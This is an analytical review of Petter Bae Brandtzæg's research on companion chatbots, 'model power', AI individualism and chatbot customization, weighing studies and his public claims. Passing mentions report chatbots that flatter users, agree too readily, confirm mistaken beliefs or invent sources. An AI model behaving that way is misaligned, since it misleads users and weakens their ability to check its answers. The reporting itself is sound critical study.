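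In May 2024, the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute published a summary of a video interview with Brandtzæg under the headline "Many people who feel lonely are saved by AI". According to the summary, chatbots can help people with social phobias interact with others, and some users value AI friendships at least as much as human ones. It also reports his warning that overly self-centred AI could endanger social capital.

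The headline goes well beyond his evidence. A researcher would need to find out how common these relationships are to know whether many lonely people benefit. Brandtzæg and Skjuve looked for people who already used Replika, and for two of the papers they specifically wanted people who considered it a friend. Interviewing such people is a good way to learn what the friendship is like, but all 19 would have called it a friendship whether half of Replika users felt that way or only 1%.

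None of the five studies had a comparison group of similar people without a chatbot, so they can't show that the chatbot made people less lonely than they would otherwise have been, which "saved" also implies. Some interviewees said that it reduced their loneliness, and they may be right. But people often look for company when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a few months later anyway.

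In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to talk with a companion chatbot or to play text-based word games for 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends.

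This result counts against a large general benefit and against the fear that a few weeks with a companion chatbot will damage most people's social lives. It does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would have had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to medium. Unlike Brandtzæg's participants, these people talked to a chatbot because the researchers had assigned them to, for ten minutes a day. A lonely person who talks to Replika for hours every night might gain or lose much more.

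The evidence is less encouraging for people who choose chatbot companions themselves. Among 1,131 users of Character.AI, another companion service, those with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Using chatbots this way was associated with lower well-being, especially among those who used them intensively, disclosed a great deal and had little support from other people. This is a correlation, and the unhappiness may have come first, as with the lonelier users of social networking sites in Brandtzæg's 2012 study. Still, isolated users who confided a lot looked worst off, and they are the people one would expect a chatbot to help.

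The evidence shows only that some lonely people value a chatbot friend and believe it helps them. Nobody has shown that this is true of many lonely people. Brandtzæg's 2023 remark that too little is known still summarizes the evidence better than the headline does.

By 2026 the University of Oslo was presenting the research in a more worried tone. The headline of its article for Forskning.no says that researchers warn about AI friends and partners, and a caption advises children and young people to stay well away from services designed for close relationships. The advice may be sensible, but the interviews on Replika friendship don't strongly support it, because the youngest participants in Brandtzæg's study were in their twenties. The teenagers in his research had used Woebot, a mental health program, for two weeks.

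## Generative AI, AI individualism and his public positions (2022–2026)

Brandtzæg thought Norway's Freedom of Expression Commission had neglected AI, especially generative AI, in its 2022 report. He had reason to notice this, because Replika, the chatbot in his friendship study, was already built on generative AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months after the report.

According to Jaere's University of Oslo article *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, the complaint grew into a research project called An AI-Powered Society. Brandtzæg led the project, which the university ran with SINTEF from February 2023 to December 2024. The Norwegian Media Authority funded it. According to the university, the project's aims included studying how generative AI can make people vulnerable to political influence and how AI-generated content can dominate public debate. The researchers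 also planned to advise on media literacy and regulation. In 2023 and 2024, Brandtzæg was also a member of the Research Council of Norway's national AI expert group.

Researchers had few concepts for the social effects of generative AI when Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad proposed two, model power and AI individualism. Model power is about what people come to believe when AI supplies their information, and AI individualism is about whom or what they turn to for help.

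### Model power

The sociologist Stein Bråten developed the theory of model power in the 1970s. A "model" here is a picture of how some part of the world works. People who have a model hold power over people who don't, because those without one have to accept someone else's.

Suppose a company's managers tell the staff that a factory will never make a profit. Only the managers have accounts and forecasts. The workers can speak as long as they like at the meeting, but they have to argue from the managers' figures, so the discussion will probably end where the managers want it to. If nobody can offer a rival analysis, the managers have a model monopoly.

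In Bråten's day, the media, scientists and other authorities held this power, and Brandtzæg and his colleagues argue that AI now has it too. Google shows an AI-generated summary above its search results, and AI-written text appears in public reports, research and encyclopedias, so people may find the same picture of the world wherever they look. Brandtzæg told Jaere that "a kind of AI layer is covering everything", and he suggests that this could lead to model monopolies.

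Chatbots add what he calls pseudo-dialogue, an illusion of real conversation. People believe they are cooperating with the chatbot, he said, "but it's one-way communication". Taken literally, this is wrong, since a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. It makes better sense as a claim about the underlying model, because one conversation does not normally change what the model has learned. A user may get a chatbot to change its answer, but the next user will probably get the original one. Brandtzæg thinks pseudo-dialogue produces pseudo-autonomy, in which users feel independent and in control while the system's owner sets the limits.

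Bråten's argument applies least well to AI on the question of alternatives, because his workers had no other model to turn to, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot can usually consult another source. Jaere's example of AI misinformation is the municipality of Tromsø, which based a proposal to close eight schools on a report that cited sources invented by AI. The case shows that AI errors can reach public decisions, but a false reference is fairly easy to expose because anyone who looks for the source will fail to find it. A slanted summary that several chatbots repeat would be harder to detect, particularly if people had stopped reading anything else. That situation would be closer to a monopoly than what happened in Tromsø.

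### From networks of people to AI

Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad set out their other theory in *AI Individualism* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. They start from Wellman's networked individualism, in which people choose their contacts more freely but still need others. They predict that many people will get more of their information, practical help and emotional support from AI and depend less on other people.

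Their most distinctive prediction is that AI individualism may reduce the importance of weak ties, the acquaintances and casual contacts outside a person's close circle. They argue that networked individualism had already reduced the importance of strong ties. For example, a chatbot can help with a spreadsheet at any hour, and the user doesn't owe it a favour in return, as they might a colleague.

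The prediction that AI will compete mainly with weak ties is somewhat surprising, since the Replika studies were about friendship. It is more plausible for general knowledge than for the local news, such as a job opening, that makes bridging capital valuable. But people often hear such news by accident while asking about something else, so if they ask a chatbot, rather than an acquaintance, about a spreadsheet, they may miss the news.

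The theory also describes how people use AI, in three dimensions:

- Co-creation means that the user and the AI develop a style of conversation together, and sometimes a personality for the AI.
- Tailored interaction and perceived autonomy means that users adapt the AI to their own needs and feel in control, although the company decides what they can adapt.
- Support and companionship means that users get comfort, information and help in judging their own situation.

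The prediction about society could be false even if all three descriptions are true. Someone can tailor a chatbot and confide in it every night, yet see as many people as before. To test the prediction, researchers would have to track over time how often people ask acquaintances for help, and compare those who take up AI with those who don't. Brandtzæg and his colleagues have not yet done this, and their studies mostly examine the three dimensions.

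### Norwegian students and ChatGPT

For *Emerging AI individualism* (2025), Brandtzæg, Følstad and Skjuve gave 166 Norwegian upper secondary students a questionnaire with open-ended questions. Most did not yet use social AI regularly. Regular users described personalized help, emotional support, entertainment and creative ideas, and some used it when making personal decisions. One student said ChatGPT was somewhere to "open up and talk about difficult things". Students also worried about misinformation, privacy and becoming emotionally dependent.

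The researchers interpreted the answers as signs of an emerging shift towards a social life that runs partly through AI. A one-time questionnaire can't show a shift, and most of these students had not made one. The study illustrates the theory well, since some teenagers clearly use AI in the ways the theory describes, but it doesn't show whether they had begun to ask other people for less.

Another study from the project comes closer to a test. As Skjuve explained in Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health*, the researchers collected questions young people had sent to ung.no, the public information service. Each of 123 students aged 16 to 20 saw two questions, each with one answer from a professional and one from ChatGPT. The researchers had edited the answers to remove wording that would reveal who wrote them. The students rated the answers and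 chose which they would recommend to someone in the same situation.

About 50 percent of the students preferred ChatGPT's answers, about 20 percent preferred the professionals', and about 30 percent liked both equally. The students found ChatGPT's answers well structured, easy to understand and empathetic. The study did not examine whether the advice was medically sound. In a follow-up, about 30 experts judged the answers. None called ChatGPT's answers directly wrong, though some thought they leaned too far towards diagnoses.

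Brandtzæg told Jaere that the result shows "how powerful this technology is". But in a larger follow-up with 440 participants, those who knew who had written each answer were more likely to prefer the professional, while those who did not know more often chose the AI. People who open ChatGPT know what they are using, so the blind test probably overstates its appeal in practice. The test also leaves out ChatGPT's main advantage, speed, because participants compared finished answers. When the study was done, ung.no took about two days on average to reply, and it says it has since cut this to about one.

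The blind test supports one assumption of AI individualism, that people can value support from AI as highly as support from a human being. It has little bearing on the rest. The students read finished answers and could not talk to ChatGPT or tailor it. The professionals at ung.no were strangers working for a public service, so a preference for ChatGPT over them does not show how it would compare with friends or acquaintances.

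### People who customize their AI

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), on which Brandtzæg is the last author, provides the most detailed evidence. It examines why people customize a chatbot, for instance by giving it standing instructions about its tone or by creating a character on Character.AI. The researchers recruited participants in Britain and the United States between November 2025 and April 2026 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research.

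The researchers screened out 858 of the 1,071 respondents because they had not customized an AI in a lasting way or were unsure whether they had. They then removed 16 who had misunderstood the idea and 28 who seemed to have used AI to write their answers, which left 169. Most of these had customized ChatGPT or another OpenAI service. Their answers fell into seven themes, and most people gave more than one reason.

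| Reason for customizing | Share of the 169 users |
|---|---|
| More useful and efficient practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| More trustworthy and reliable answers | 24% |
| More disagreement and honest criticism | 19% |
| A more human, or more machine-like, manner | 14% |
| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of the user's own thinking | 10% |

Practical help is most common, as it was in Brandtzæg and Følstad's 2017 survey. In research on ChatGPT that Skjuve and others published in 2024, people also wanted help with tasks such as writing and editing. The 40 percent for support or companionship is much higher than the 12 percent with social motives in 2017, but the two samples are very different, and people who customize a chatbot may care more than most about its manner. Some also wanted warmth from an AI they used for work. Only 26 percent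 described uses that seemed social, such as talking to it when bored.

Skjuve and colleagues conclude that their findings support all three dimensions of AI individualism. The selection of participants nearly guaranteed this result for tailoring, since everyone in the sample had tailored an AI. The 1,071 people they screened out may be more informative, since all of them had experience with social AI but only about a fifth said clearly that they had tailored one.

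The evidence for support is more convincing. About 79 percent said customizing improved the AI's help, mostly with practical tasks, and 8 percent described it as a place to talk about difficult things. One of them used it to avoid upsetting a partner, family and friends. This comes closest to the substitution the theory predicts, although the user was sparing people close to them rather than acquaintances.

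The strength of the evidence for co-creation depends on how the term is defined. Fifty-five percent of participants said they had customized the AI alone, and some thought it absurd to consult a program about its own design. Another 41 percent had involved the AI, with some asking it to improve their instructions and a few asking what name it would like. Skjuve and colleagues argue that the AI influences the process even when users don't consult it, because people try an instruction, look at the reply and adjust. About 70 percent had changed their settings later. But by that standard, adjusting a recipe after tasting the food would also be co-creation, and it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the theory.

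The study is also relevant to pseudo-autonomy. Many users felt that they owned and controlled the AI they had shaped, and one compared its success to watching one's children do well at school. The provider still sets the system's basic instructions, its safety rules and the range of possible changes. The users' answers show that they felt in control, while the limits on that control follow from how companies run these services. The study did not measure how closely the customized chatbots followed instructions. At least one participant noticed the limits, having told a chatbot to stop flattering and found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

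Skjuve and colleagues didn't examine whether customizing an AI leads people to rely less on others, and they recommend long-term studies to find out.

### Does AI weaken judgement?

Brandtzæg has drawn broader conclusions in public. The broadest appears in the title of a second version of Jaere's article, the University of Oslo's *Researcher: "AI weakens our judgement"*. In the interview, Brandtzæg was more careful, saying that studies show AI *can* weaken critical thinking, and that it affects language and moral judgement.

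Jaere does not name these studies. The article's two references are the chapter on AI individualism, which is theoretical, and the mental health study, which measured what students liked. Jaere also reports that Brandtzæg and his colleagues have reviewed research in which people call themselves critical of AI but follow its advice anyway. In an August 2025 survey by the Norwegian Communications Authority, 91 percent of Norwegians worried about false information from AI services.

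Following advice does not in itself show bad judgement, because the advice may be good. Better evidence would be that people follow bad advice as readily as good, or that they reason worse on a later task without AI than people who never had its help. Skjuve and colleagues cite some research relevant to the first possibility. Bo and colleagues (2025) found that users may check answers less carefully when a chatbot flatters them and agrees too readily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to confirm a user's mistaken beliefs. These findings are good reasons to worry about particular designs, but they do not show a lasting loss of ability.

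Brandtzæg's own research group has also produced contrary evidence. Nearly a fifth of the people in the customization study wanted their AI to challenge them, for example by finding weak arguments, and participants in the mental health experiment became less favourable to AI answers when they knew their source. Neither result shows that anyone's thinking improved, but they do suggest that people are not uniformly passive towards AI and that labelling its output may help. The evidence supports Brandtzæg's qualified claim, which uses the word "can", better than it supports the university's headline.

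### Opting out, and American models

Brandtzæg also argues that people can largely avoid social media but not AI, because companies have built it into word processors, email programs, online newspapers and social media itself. This is convincing as a claim about exposure, since a person who never opens ChatGPT will still read text it generated. But people can choose whether to rely on AI for advice or comfort, and most of the 166 students had not made a habit of it. Regulators would need different measures for exposure and reliance, because a rule about labelling AI text would not help someone who chooses to confide in a chatbot.

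Brandtzæg fears that American information will affect Norwegians' values, norms and decisions, partly because he and his colleagues estimate that as little as 0.1 percent of the material in models like ChatGPT is Norwegian. Norway has only about 0.07 percent of the world's population, so its share would be tiny even in a perfectly fair worldwide collection of text. The share also doesn't show which values a chatbot expresses, because companies also train their models to answer in particular ways. Researchers could test this by putting the same questions about, say, parental leave or gun ownership to chatbots and to representative samples of Norwegians and Americans. Brandtzæg's criticism of who owns AI doesn't depend on the estimate. AI is "not a public, democratic project", he told Jaere, and a few American companies and billionaires control it.

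### The argument with Zuckerberg

Brandtzæg developed the point about ownership in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), an opinion piece that Tech Policy Press published on August 12. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had proposed in an essay that everyone should have a personal, superintelligent AI agent that would understand their goals and work for them. Brandtzæg agreed that everyone should benefit from AI and that a single, centralized superintelligence would be dangerous, but he objected to the idea that a good society would emerge if each person had a sufficiently capable assistant.

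Part of his objection is about power. Personal agents create an "illusion of decentralization", he wrote, because the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Zuckerberg had suggested auctioning computing power at the lowest available price, and Brandtzæg replied that auctions favour those who can pay over those in need. This arrangement is pseudo-autonomy on the scale of a whole society. The seriousness of the problem depends a good deal on competition, because a company has less power over people who can move to a rival and take their agent's memory of them along.

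He also feared for relationships, because personal agents might replace some social capital with "AI capital", resources that privately owned systems supply on demand and that nobody has to earn by helping others. Human relationships are valuable partly because people disagree with us and expect things from us, whereas an agent can simulate care without needing any in return. The users who asked their AI for criticism are a partial exception, though they can stop the criticism whenever they like.

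Two years after an interview with him appeared under a headline about AI saving the lonely, Brandtzæg gave more space to the risk. He accepted that an agent that is always available could be "a lifeline" for isolated people, but cited research linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with others, though the loneliness may have come first. Zuckerberg's supporters could answer that an agent that handles someone's paperwork leaves them more time for friends. The customization study left open whether AI replaces human contact or frees time for it.

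### What he wants done

Brandtzæg told Jaere that such an intrusive technology requires regulation. In the opinion piece, he supported this with a recent judgment against Meta. A jury had found that the company misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. A judge in New Mexico then ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to address harms from its products, on top of an earlier penalty of $375 million. Brandtzæg concluded that access to a private service can't replace public oversight. The case concerned Meta's existing platforms, so it is better evidence about how a company may treat its users than about personal AI agents.

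He is less specific about what the rules should be. He asks which kinds of AI should be public goods, which decisions should stay with democratic bodies, and how AI could strengthen schools, health services and local communities. Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad call for a "hybrid social design" that combines human and AI relationships responsibly in *AI Individualism* (2026), a shorter article for computer scientists.

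The more concrete proposals come from his studies with Skjuve. The customization paper advises companies to tell users which parts of an AI's behaviour they can and can't change. Skjuve has also suggested to Science Norway that young people may need their own AI services, run by organisations without commercial interests, because age limits are hard to enforce.
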